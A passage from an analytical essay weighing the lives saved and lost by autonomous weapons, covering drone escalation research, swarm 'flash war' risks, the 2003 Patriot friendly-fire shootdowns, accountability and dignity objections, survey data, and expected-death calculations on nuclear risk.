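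The break-even formula for wars also applies to escalation. If drones halve the chance that a clash becomes a war, the number of clashes has to more than double before there are more wars. Lin-Greenberg's evidence supports a rise in clashes and a fall in escalation, but doesn't show how large either is. In the wargames, all three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. These results don't show that drones remove the risk of war entirely, because a strike on one missile site isn't a war and some wars start in other ways.

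### Longer and deadlier civil wars

Lin-Greenberg mostly studied crises between states that were not yet at war. In *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) reach a gloomier conclusion about fighting within a country. They report that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, while the number of armed groups outside government control that had launched a drone attack rose from six to 91.

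They argue that cheap drones make civil wars more likely to start, because rebels can afford some of the airpower that only governments used to have. In Myanmar, an engineer working for one rebel group built drones in a cave with a 3D printer and parts from Chinese commercial models. Drones also let foreign governments intervene without risking their own soldiers. In Sudan, Iran and Egypt supplied drones to the army, while the United Arab Emirates supplied its opponents. Once a war starts, constant surveillance makes it hard for either side to advance unseen, so the war is less likely to end quickly.

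Longer wars can cancel the benefit of a lower death rate, just as more frequent wars can. Suppose a civil war would kill 10,000 people a year for three years, or 30,000 in total. If drones reduced yearly deaths by 25% but the war lasted five years, 37,500 people would die. The two effects would cancel out if the war lasted four years, a third longer than it would have without drones.

Schwartz and colleagues support their argument with examples and counts, not with a statistical comparison of similar wars with and without drones. Some of their examples are hard to interpret. The M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo failed in 2012–13 without air support, but captured two large cities in early 2025 with the help of Rwandan drone strikes. Rwanda also supported the rebels in other ways, so it's difficult to say how much the drones contributed. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge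 counterexamples, such as Azerbaijan's rapid victory over Armenia, in which it used Turkish drones to destroy much of the Armenian army's equipment.

A longer war isn't always the worse outcome. One of their examples is the war in Ukraine, which isn't a civil war. Drones have helped the smaller army there avoid defeat, and without them the fighting might have ended sooner, with a Russian victory. Someone who counts help for outnumbered defenders as a benefit also has to count the deaths in the additional years of war as a harm.

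### What autonomy adds to remote operation

All of Lin-Greenberg's experiments, and most of the examples from Schwartz and colleagues, involve drones that people fly from a distance. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is still an unanswered question. Some of the findings are more likely to carry over than others:

| Finding about remotely operated drones | Whether it applies to autonomous weapons |
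|---|---|
| Leaders use force more readily | Probably, because no crew is at risk in either case |
| Rivals shoot at drones more readily | Probably, for the same reason |
| Countries retaliate less when they lose one | Only if people still choose the response |
| Civil wars start more easily and last longer | Possibly more so, if autonomy reduces the skill needed |

The finding about retaliation is the most important of these to the case for the weapons, and the least secure. The wargame teams showed restraint during half an hour of discussion, when someone could ask whether a strike was worth the risk. A machine programmed to fire back could start the next round of violence before any such discussion began.

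*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how two swarms of autonomous weapons might start fighting by mistake. During a political crisis, two countries deploy swarms close to each other. Each swarm has to detect and respond to an attack within a fraction of a second, because it might be destroyed if it waits. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or misreads a sudden movement, and opens fire. The other fires back, and the exchange is well under way before anyone on either side understands what happened. Neither country could have tested for this in advance, because neither could rehearse with the other's swarm.

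Altmann and Sauer compare this with past interactions between commercial algorithms. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-frequency trading programs played an essential part in the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which stopped when automatic safeguards suspended trading. They note that no authority could suspend a battle between two countries in the same way. During the Cold War, early-warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack, in one case because of sunlight reflected off clouds, but people had time to check them because any missile or bomber would have taken minutes or hours to arrive.

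Nobody has the data to estimate how much that checking reduces the risk of accidental war, but invented figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose rival swarms come close to each other 1,000 times a year, and each encounter has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a false alarm that starts a war. The chance of an accidental war is then about 1% a year. If people had time to check and caught 99 of every 100 false alarms, it would fall to about 0.01%.

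An army could reduce the danger by programming its machines to hold fire until an enemy hits them. Supporters make a similar assumption when they say that a robot can wait to see whether a man in a doorway is a fighter. An appraisal has to make the same assumption when it estimates civilian deaths as when it estimates the risk of accidental war. It can assume that the weapons wait in both situations only if armies would accept losing machines in both. Likewise, opponents who assume that the machines fire quickly when they discuss escalation have to assume it when they discuss civilians. Armies have their own reason for caution, since Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that fast machines could also destroy friendly forces before anyone could stop them.

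### The temptation to strike first

Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to encourage deliberate attacks, because swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and can overwhelm defences from many directions at once. That would weaken crisis stability, which depends on neither side gaining by striking first.

Suppose A's leaders value continued peace at 0, a war that they start at −40 and a war that B starts at −100. If they think the probability that B is about to attack is *q*, waiting has an expected value of −100*q*, so they do better to strike if *q* is above 40%. Now suppose swarms make a surprise attack more effective, so that A's leaders value a war they start at −20 and a war B starts at −120. The threshold then falls to about 17%. B's leaders can do the same calculation, and knowing that A has become more willing to strike gives them another reason to attack.

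This seems to contradict Schwartz and colleagues, who argue that drones make surprise harder. Both claims may be true, but for different targets. Drones can easily see and hit tanks crossing open ground, whereas airfields and headquarters stay in one place, and a swarm might reach them with little warning. Whether autonomy makes striking first more attractive would then depend on how much of a country's military strength is in fixed places and how well it can defend them.

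Altmann and Sauer concede that their escalation mechanisms don't apply against an enemy without autonomous weapons. The danger of these weapons reacting to each other and escalating a war is greatest between equally matched sides, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues' case about outbreak is strongest for lopsided wars. Adding the worst estimates for outbreak and escalation would therefore be a mistake, because no war can be both lopsided and equally matched.

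### RAND's game with thinking machines

RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power. Yuna Wong, who led the work, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that every side had autonomous weapons and AI, and that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate that fast too.

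RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines as a way to show resolve. This is worrying because a government that gave its machines more autonomy to look determined would be giving up control at the most dangerous moment. The researchers thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that it wanted to de-escalate.

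They also suggested that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones, and Lin-Greenberg's results may explain why. If an enemy expects a strike for killing a crew but only a protest for destroying a drone, it has more reason to leave the crew alone. A restrained response to the loss of a drone keeps the clash small, but it may also make attacks on drones more likely.

RAND called its study exploratory, and the study had no matching game in which people made all the decisions. It therefore shows that experienced players can unintentionally escalate in this way, but not how often real commanders would, or how much of the escalation was due to autonomy. Remote control can also cause misunderstandings. Breaking Defense (2024), describing a different game about the South China Sea, noted that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link works.

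Even so, a small added risk from autonomy would change the result. In the example at the start of this section, uncrewed weapons saved lives because they cut the chance of escalation from 10% to 4%. If machine speed added half a percentage point, the benefit would disappear, and if it added two points, there would be 2,980 more deaths a year than with crewed weapons.

Other researchers are less worried. Burdette, Mueller and colleagues at RAND examined six ways AI could contribute to a war and concluded that it probably won't. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that most of the literature focuses on dangers such as "flash wars" rather than on how AI might help a state bargain. Better information can prevent some wars, and Lin-Greenberg's dissertation argues that surveillance drones calm crises by showing each side what the other is doing. An appraisal should count that as a benefit, but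 autonomous surveillance doesn't require an autonomous weapon.

### Nuclear deterrence

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the effect of AI on stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Autonomous weapons could threaten this capability without carrying nuclear warheads. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could attack missile launchers, command centres, antennas and sensors, and that autonomous vehicles could help to find submarines.

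A few surviving submarines are enough to retaliate, so an attacker has to find nearly all of them. Suppose a country keeps four at sea, and a rival has an independent 50% chance of locating each one. The chance of locating all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the chance for each rises to 90%, the chance for all four rises to about 66%. Modest improvements in tracking therefore make little difference at first but a large difference later. A single breakthrough in detection could also expose all the submarines together. The chances would then not be independent, and the rival could become able to find all four sooner.

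A country that finds another's submarines must still destroy them all at once, and their owner can respond with decoys, quieter vessels or more patrols. But Altmann and Sauer argue that an attack can be dangerous even if it is unlikely to succeed. A government that fears losing its weapons may decide to launch on warning, before it knows whether an attack is real. It would then have only minutes to recognise a false alarm, so the chance of a nuclear war could rise even if no rival built a swarm capable of disarming it.

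## Judging the loss of human control

A leader who must decide in three minutes whether a nuclear alarm is real has formal authority but little control. Human control requires that a person have enough understanding, time and power to decide whether to use force, and to stop it.

People who object to losing human control over weapons may mean that weaker control leads to harm, such as accidents, crimes that nobody is held responsible for, and massacres that soldiers would have refused to carry out. Those harms should be counted along with other deaths. The objection may instead be that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if fewer people die as a result. Comparing death tolls can't answer that second objection.

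### How Patriot crews lost control

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Patriot's computer misclassified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The Patriot's operators had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing both men aboard.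 If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

People made that decision, but they understood too little. The computer's criteria covered radar-homing missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of what was flying nearby.

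In the second case, nobody decided to shoot. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes the case in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so batteries kept their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor searched for its target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

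The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none hurt anyone. The other two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down only about one flight in 20,000. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare mistake could account for a large share of the engagements. An operator wondering whether to trust the computer needs the 18% figure, while the rate per flight is needed to forecast deaths in a future air campaign.

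If those nine missiles would have killed more than three people in total, the Patriots saved lives compared with having no defence. A fairer comparison is with the same Patriots under better control. Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct. But if narrower criteria and working communications would have kept all nine interceptions and spared both aircraft, the three deaths resulted from poor control, and the army could have avoided them without giving up automation.

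Poor control also made the Patriots less useful militarily. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, but if they had, the units would often have had too little time to ask.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that some of the skills operators needed to keep track of nearby aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. Official policy required "positive human control", but Hawley says this could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

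But the two shootdowns can't show how much the operators' supervision helped. Accident inquiries examine the mistaken shots that crews failed to prevent, and nobody has published a count of the ones they prevented.

### Human approval in 2026

Armies now also use AI to propose targets for people to approve. These systems aren't autonomous weapons, but they show that human approval can give less control when the machine works faster than the people checking it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled target selection helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, though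 this was a warning from critics rather than a measurement.

Human review should be judged by how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a human must approve every strike. Reviewers with time to investigate might catch 80 of the errors, which leaves 20 mistaken strikes, while reviewers who approve each target within seconds might catch five, which leaves 95.

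Some evidence comes from Somalia, where *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI and found that civilian harm increased. The Intercept's version of the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), reported no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This undercuts the claim that AI has already made strikes safer. It doesn't establish that AI made each strike deadlier, because more frequent strikes can kill more civilians in total even if each one kills fewer. But if the software made additional strikes possible, a broad assessment should count the deaths from those strikes against it.

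### Crimes that nobody answers for

Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the problem of accountability with an invented case. Tests show that an autonomous aircraft fails to recognise certain civilian buildings 5% of the time, but the manufacturer falsifies the figure to 0.5% to win the contract. The defence secretary passes the aircraft on with a vague warning about civilian buildings. A commander interprets the warning loosely and sends the aircraft over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. Everyone did something wrong, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to convict any of them of a war crime. Such a conviction normally requires proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to find when even the designers can't explain what the machine did. A court also can't easily blame a commander for failing to control a subordinate when the subordinate is a machine that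 acts faster than the commander can.

A court could still convict the manufacturer of fraud, so the gap concerns only responsibility for the bombing. Wood also says in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that the accountability objection has met "compelling counterarguments".

The Patriot cases weren't war crimes, but they show that having a human operator doesn't guarantee accountability. American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", and the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers readied, for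 failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An appraisal should therefore count only the accountability that autonomy removes, and not assume that every crime under human control ends in a conviction.

If we count only deaths, accountability matters because it deters unlawful killing. Suppose an army unlawfully kills 80 civilians a year, but would kill 100 if its members did not fear trial. If autonomous weapons made half of these killings impossible to prosecute, and deterrence weakened in proportion, the army would kill 90 a year, ten more than before. Victims' families also have an interest in seeing someone answer for a crime, which a count of deaths leaves out.

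### Rulers who don't need soldiers

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. In repression, for example, a ruler whose machines always obey has more control than one who depends on soldiers, while the soldiers those machines replace have lost the power to refuse.

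Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Human Rights Watch's warning that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots would not. The threat of refusal can save lives even when nobody refuses, because it discourages the order. Suppose that firing on an uprising would kill 1,000 people, soldiers would refuse 30% of the time, and a ruler who fears this gives the order in only 20% of uprisings:

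- With soldiers: 0.2 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 140 expected deaths per uprising
- With machines, if the ruler gives the order as often: 0.2 × 1,000 = 200
- With machines, if the ruler gives the order twice as often: 0.4 × 1,000 = 400

Most of the increase comes from the ruler's greater willingness to give the order. These figures are invented, and the result again depends on the baseline. A ruler with remotely operated drones needs only a few loyal operators, and if they would almost never refuse, remote control has already removed most of the protection. Export controls might keep autonomous weapons from some rulers, but not from one who can build them at home.

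A machine that is good enough for a battlefield may still be unacceptable for policing a demonstration. Human rights law treats killing by the police as a rare exception and has no equivalent of the rule that lets an army cause some civilian deaths while attacking a military target.

### Counting each death once

Because loss of control is a cause of death rather than a separate kind of death, the deaths it leads to are easy to count twice. Suppose battles too fast for people to stop add a 1% yearly chance of an accidental war that would kill 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. An analyst who enters these deaths under both "escalation" and "loss of control" gets 200. If the weapons save 150 lives a year in battle, the mistake turns a net gain of 50 lives into a net loss of 50.

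The remedy is to sort deaths by the event that kills people, and to record the causes separately:

| Event | How weak control contributes | Where to count the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A battery shoots down a friendly aircraft | Operators trust a mistaken computer | Battlefield deaths |
| Two swarms start a war by mistake | Nobody has time to stop them | Outbreak and escalation |
| An army kills more civilians unlawfully | Commanders no longer fear a trial | Battlefield deaths |
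| A ruler's machines fire on a crowd | No soldiers are there to refuse | Repression |

Skipped tests could also have contributed to the accident in the top row, but its deaths should still be counted only once. Double counting is a particular risk with estimates drawn from combat records. If an estimate gives the number of civilians that a weapon killed in actual use, it already includes those who died because operators were inattentive, so adding an allowance for poor supervision would count them again.

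The possible loss of mercy also matters. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a soldier may spare someone whom the law allows him to kill, while a machine that always used as much force as the law permits would not. But machines also wouldn't act out of anger. Wood cites an American military survey from the Iraq War in which 7% of marines and 4% of soldiers admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. No comparable figure exists for the people soldiers spared, so it isn't clear whether losing mercy or removing anger would have the larger effect.

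### Being killed by a machine's decision

The other objection is based on human dignity, and it would remain even if machines made no mistakes and every crime ended in a trial. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe two versions of it.

The philosopher Peter Asaro's 2012 version of the argument concerns a duty of the killer. He argues that killing someone is justifiable only if it isn't arbitrary, and that it is arbitrary unless it rests on "a considered and informed decision". A machine can't make that decision, however accurately it tells soldiers from civilians, because only a human being can appreciate the value of a life and what its loss means. Asaro would let a machine with better judgement than a soldier's advise the soldier, but not replace him. He also thinks that having a human involved isn't always enough, since someone who presses a button without enough time or information may be no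 better than an automaton. This is close to Hawley's complaint about the warm body at the control station.

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, based his version on the victim's right to be treated as a complete and unique human being, above all when their life is at stake. A person facing a machine can't make "an appeal to the humanity of the person on the other side". The machine follows rules set before the encounter, so nothing the victim does as an individual can change its decision, and they lose even the hope of being spared.

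The difference matters if the people at risk would prefer the machine. People can usually waive their own rights. If villagers in a war zone would rather face machines that halved their chance of being killed by mistake, their consent might answer Heyns's objection, though enemy soldiers are unlikely to consent. The villagers' consent wouldn't answer Asaro's objection, because they can't release an army from a duty to think before it kills.

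An obvious reply to both versions is that war is already impersonal. An artillery crew fires at a point on a map and never sees the people there or hears them plead. Armies train soldiers to shoot at a human shape before they can reflect. If killing without a personal encounter violates dignity, most killing in modern war already does so, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not stop it.

This reply weakens Heyns's argument more than Asaro's. People under an artillery barrage have no one to appeal to, but somebody decided to shell that place at that time and can be asked why. A drilled soldier can still lower his rifle. Asaro's supporters can therefore say that artillery meets his condition and an autonomous weapon doesn't. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy the tanks in a particular valley has also made a decision. It is less specific than choosing each tank, though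 perhaps no less specific than shelling the whole valley. Asaro therefore needs to explain how specific a decision has to be, and why.

Wood thinks the dignity objection depends on moral intuitions that not everyone shares, and offers an argument that doesn't rely on them. If autonomous weapons are as fast, accurate and expendable as their supporters expect, they would have little need to kill, and the laws of war forbid unnecessary harm. This challenges the most optimistic supporters, but the argument is weaker if the weapons are only slightly better than soldiers.

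### A weight, a limit or a threshold

Someone who accepts the dignity objection still has to decide how much it matters compared with the lives the weapons might save. They could count each killing decided by a machine as somewhat worse than one decided by a person, and weigh that added harm against the lives saved. They could instead treat the objection as a limit that no number of lives saved can override, or as one that gives way once enough lives are at stake.

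Suppose an army will kill 100 enemy soldiers whichever weapons it uses, but fewer civilians will die if machines choose the targets. The weight adds the equivalent of half a death to each of the 100 killings, or 50 in all, and the threshold is 1,000 lives:

| Civilians saved | Weight | Absolute limit | Limit with a threshold |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 20 | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| 200 | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |
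| 2,000 | Permit | Forbid | Permit |

The loss of human control is easiest to combine with the rest of an appraisal when it is treated as an extra weight on each death. If machines cut total deaths by a share *r*, the extra weight *w* that cancels the gain is *r* / (1 − *r*), the same formula as for additional wars. For example, a 20% cut in deaths brings no net gain if being killed by a machine's decision is 25% worse than being killed by a person's. But there is no agreed way to set *w*, and many who hold the dignity objection would say that putting a number on it misses the point.

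An absolute limit is consistent with that point, but it would forbid the machines even if they would save a million people. Anyone setting such a limit must also decide how much risk to allow. An interceptor fired at a rocket might fall on a passer-by, and a limit that forbade any chance of this would rule out nearly every automatic defence.

A threshold avoids the most extreme results, but its exact level is hard to defend. The outcome also depends on whether the threshold applies to each operation or to the whole war. A hundred operations that each save 20 people fall short of the threshold individually, even though they save 2,000 people in total.

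Calculating the benefits and harms is worthwhile even for someone who believes in an absolute limit, because it shows how many lives would be lost by keeping to it. An appraisal that includes a weight for dignity shouldn't also reject the result on grounds of dignity, since that counts the same objection twice.

### Duties first, consequences where they are silent

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's "confluence model," if an argument from duties or rights applies to a use of autonomous weapons, its conclusion can't be overridden. Otherwise, the use is judged by its consequences, including effects on peace and stability.

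Their justification is partly legal. International law contains a few norms, known as *jus cogens*, that states may not set aside for the sake of a greater good, and Amoroso and Tamburrini assume that the basic rules of war and human rights are among them. Even if they are right, a ban on letting machines choose lawful targets may not have the same status, since it is far less established than the ban on deliberately attacking civilians.

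Attacks by machines on other machines are a good test of the model. If two uncrewed aircraft fight over an empty ocean, or an autonomous weapon disables a military satellite, nobody's dignity is at stake and there is no war crime to answer for. Duties and rights give no reason to forbid such attacks, so whether they are permissible depends on their consequences. The model allows Iron Dome to work without human approval, provided that officers choose the area it defends, because it attacks rockets and Amoroso and Tamburrini expect no destabilising effects. It forbids the underwater vehicles that trail missile submarines because of their effect on nuclear deterrence.

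The Patriot is a harder case. It seems to belong with Iron Dome because both of its mistaken shots were at what the computer had classified as missiles, but those targets were aircraft with people in them. Whether duties apply therefore depends on both what a weapon is meant to attack and the chance that it will hit someone. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar point about systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. Where civilians may be nearby, they require an operator with time to veto an attack. Applying that rule to a Patriot in crowded airspace would not have saved the Tornado, whose attackers had a minute to think and still fired, so the operator must also be able to tell when a veto is needed.

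Strict priority can also produce odd results. The model would forbid a machine from choosing to kill ten enemy soldiers, even if this saved 1,000 civilians. Yet it could permit a weapon that attacked only other machines but added a 1% chance of a war killing a million people (10,000 expected deaths), as long as the weapon was expected to save 11,000 lives elsewhere. People who think the wrong lies in a machine making the decision to kill will accept this, but those who care mainly about how many people die have a strong reason to reject the model.

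Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the practical worry that a commander in difficulty might turn weapons meant for machines against people. If that were likely, the risk would count against permitting even the harmless duel over the ocean.

### What people in nine countries think

In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, people gave the lowest rating to an AI-controlled defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom.

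The same people were also asked whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Averages for five of the countries show how far apart the two answers were:

| Country | The autonomous defence system is appropriate (1–7) | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control (1–7) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 |
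| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 |

One explanation is that many people weigh the principle against other considerations, or see it as a limit that gives way when enough is at stake, and think defending their country can outweigh it. The wording may also have played a part. The question about the weapon described a defensive system destroying "enemy units" and didn't mention killing, so some people may have imagined it shooting at vehicles. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition on principle. In Britain, 233 of the 1,000 respondents didn't rate the weapon, while 66 didn't rate the principle, which suggests many people found the concrete case harder to judge.

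A majority can be mistaken about ethics, so none of this shows whether Asaro and Heyns are right. It does bear on what voters might tolerate, and on any attempt to set the weight *w* by asking people. For that purpose, the survey has a serious gap because it didn't include Ukraine, where people have had to live with both the drones and the threat the drones are meant to stop.

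## Working the sum with numbers

Anyone who leaves dignity aside or gives it only a modest weight still has to add up the deaths, which Amoroso and Tamburrini never did. The fullest public attempt began with Aguirre's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), a post setting out the views of the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2015 open letter. Kyle Bogosian replied in the comments. Both gave figures, so we can check their arithmetic, correct one mistake and repeat the sum with newer data.

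### Billions of deaths against thousands

Aguirre starts with the cost of a large nuclear war, which would most likely kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. The estimates that Aguirre cites put the probability of such a war over the next few decades between about 0.5% and 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth, the expected cost would be:

- Low end: 0.5% × 10% × 1 billion = 500,000 lives
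- High end: 20% × 10% × 7 billion = 140 million lives

Aguirre rounds the second figure to 150 million. The 10% is a relative rise, so a risk of 0.5% becomes 0.55%, not 10.5%. Misreading it as ten percentage points would give 100 million to 700 million deaths, a far stronger claim.

The post also puts the expected economic loss at $0.1 trillion to $10 trillion. In a reply, Aguirre called this a "super rough estimate" based on the war destroying a significant part of a decade's world output, which totals about $1 quadrillion. Losing all of it would make the range $0.5 trillion to $20 trillion. If $10 million could save one life, as in the earlier public-health example, $20 trillion would be worth two million lives. That is a little over 1% of the 140 million at the high end, small enough to leave the economic loss out of the rest of the sum.

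Aguirre doubts that replacing soldiers with machines could save this many lives. The machines would save nobody in an all-out nuclear war, and a conventional war large enough for them to save that many would probably turn nuclear.

Bogosian replied by counting deaths across many wars rather than in a single imagined one. State-based conflicts, in which at least one side is a government, were then killing about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut these deaths by 25%, it would save 87,000 × 0.25 × 30 = 652,500 lives over thirty years. Bogosian conceded that a 10% rise in nuclear risk would still outweigh this, but thought 10% was too pessimistic.

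The concession went slightly too far, because at the low end of Aguirre's range a 10% rise causes 500,000 deaths and the weapons save 652,500 lives, a net saving of 152,500. Someone who accepts everything in the post, including the 10%, can still favour the weapons by choosing the lowest probability and the lowest death toll. Aguirre saw this and replied that the numbers could balance only at the optimistic end of the range.

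They also disagreed about where in the range the best guess lies. Bogosian multiplied rough midpoints, 10% and four billion deaths, and got 40 million expected deaths, well below the middle of the range. Aguirre thought the mean was somewhere in the middle, depending on the weights. Bogosian's method is right if the two uncertainties are independent, but the average is higher if a high probability goes together with a high death toll. An even chance of the two extreme cases, for example, gives about 70 million. Bogosian, though a defender of the weapons, admitted that this made little difference and that the risk of escalation to nuclear war now seemed "much more important than some of these direct impacts".

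### A mistake in the formula

Aguirre also put the argument into algebra. Suppose a war between human armies kills *N* combatants and has a probability *Pn* of leading to a nuclear war that kills *M* people. Sending machines saves the *N* combatants but raises the probability to *Py*. The expected deaths are:

- With soldiers: *N* + *Pn* × *M*
- With machines: *Py* × *M*

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra deaths that result from using machines:

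(*Py* − *Pn*) × *M* − *N*

Aguirre's post instead gives (*Py* − *Pn*) × (*M* − *N*), which a reader correctly questioned in the comments. If machines leave the nuclear risk unchanged, *Py* equals *Pn* and the post's formula gives zero, even though the machines have saved *N* lives. That formula fits a different case, in which the machines save nobody and *N* combatants die whoever does the fighting, unless a nuclear war kills *M* people instead.

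The mistake hardly matters when the added risk is large, but it can reverse the verdict when the risk is small. With 50,000 combatants and four billion nuclear deaths, the two formulas give:

| Added chance of nuclear war | Extra deaths, correct formula | Extra deaths, formula in the post |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,950,000 | 3,999,950 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 0 | 49,999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −10,000 | 40,000 |

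The break-even point is where (*Py* − *Pn*) × *M* equals *N*, so an added probability of *N*/*M* cancels the saving. Here that is 50,000 divided by four billion, or 1 in 80,000. The formula in the post has no such point because, under it, any rise in risk is a net loss.

Aguirre's conclusion mostly holds after the correction. *M* is so much larger than *N* that even a very small added risk makes the exchange a bad one. But the added risk must still be above *N*/*M*, and the argument requires some reason to think that it is.

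### How much extra risk cancels the saving

The same method works for thirty years of wars. If *S* is the number of lives saved and *P* is the existing probability of a nuclear war, the relative rise in that probability that cancels the saving is:

Break-even rise = *S* / (*P* × *M*)

With Bogosian's 652,500 lives, the results are:

| Case | Probability | Deaths in the war | Break-even rise | New probability |
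|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low end | 0.5% | 1 billion | 13% | 0.565% |
| Middle | 10% | 4 billion | 0.16% | 10.016% |
| High end | 20% | 7 billion | 0.05% | 20.009% |

At the low end, the weapons can make nuclear war an eighth more likely and still save lives on balance. At the high end, a rise of one part in 2,000 is enough for them to cause more deaths than they prevent. No one could detect a change that small, and whether it should decide the matter depends on which decision rule one accepts, not on the calculation.

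Most of the difference comes from the probability. If deaths stay at one billion, raising the probability from 0.5% to 20% cuts the break-even rise from 13% to 0.33%. Raising deaths to seven billion while keeping the probability at 0.5% cuts it only to 1.9%.

The death toll is uncertain too. Estimates in the billions depend largely on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Someone pointed out in another comment on Aguirre's post that experts disagree on how likely or severe this would be, and Aguirre accepted the point. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) puts the lives at stake in the hundreds of millions. With 300 million deaths and a probability of 0.5%, the break-even rise is about 44%.

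Bogosian gave no evidence for the 25% cut, and the calculation applies all of it from the first year. If armies adopted the weapons gradually, so that the cut grew steadily from zero to 25% over the thirty years, the saving would be about half as large.

The result also depends on the baseline. Aguirre notes that small drones with human pilots could provide most of the same advantages under a ban, except where an enemy can block the signal. Suppose remote control alone would cut deaths by 20%, and autonomy adds only the last five percentage points. Autonomy then saves 130,500 lives, and the break-even rise at the low end drops from 13% to 2.6%. The estimate of added nuclear risk has to use the same baseline.

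### The same sum with newer figures

War has become deadlier since 2020. *UCDP* (2026), from Uppsala University's Conflict Data Program, reports about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. Only some of these are comparable with Bogosian's 87,000. Rustad's *Conflict Trends* (2026) reports about 153,000 battle deaths in state-based conflicts. Another 14,500 people died in fighting between groups such as drug cartels, and 76,500 in "one-sided violence", in which an armed force kills civilians.

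The 25% cut does not apply to the one-sided killings, because they were deliberate. They rose mainly because of massacres in Sudan after a paramilitary force captured El Fasher.

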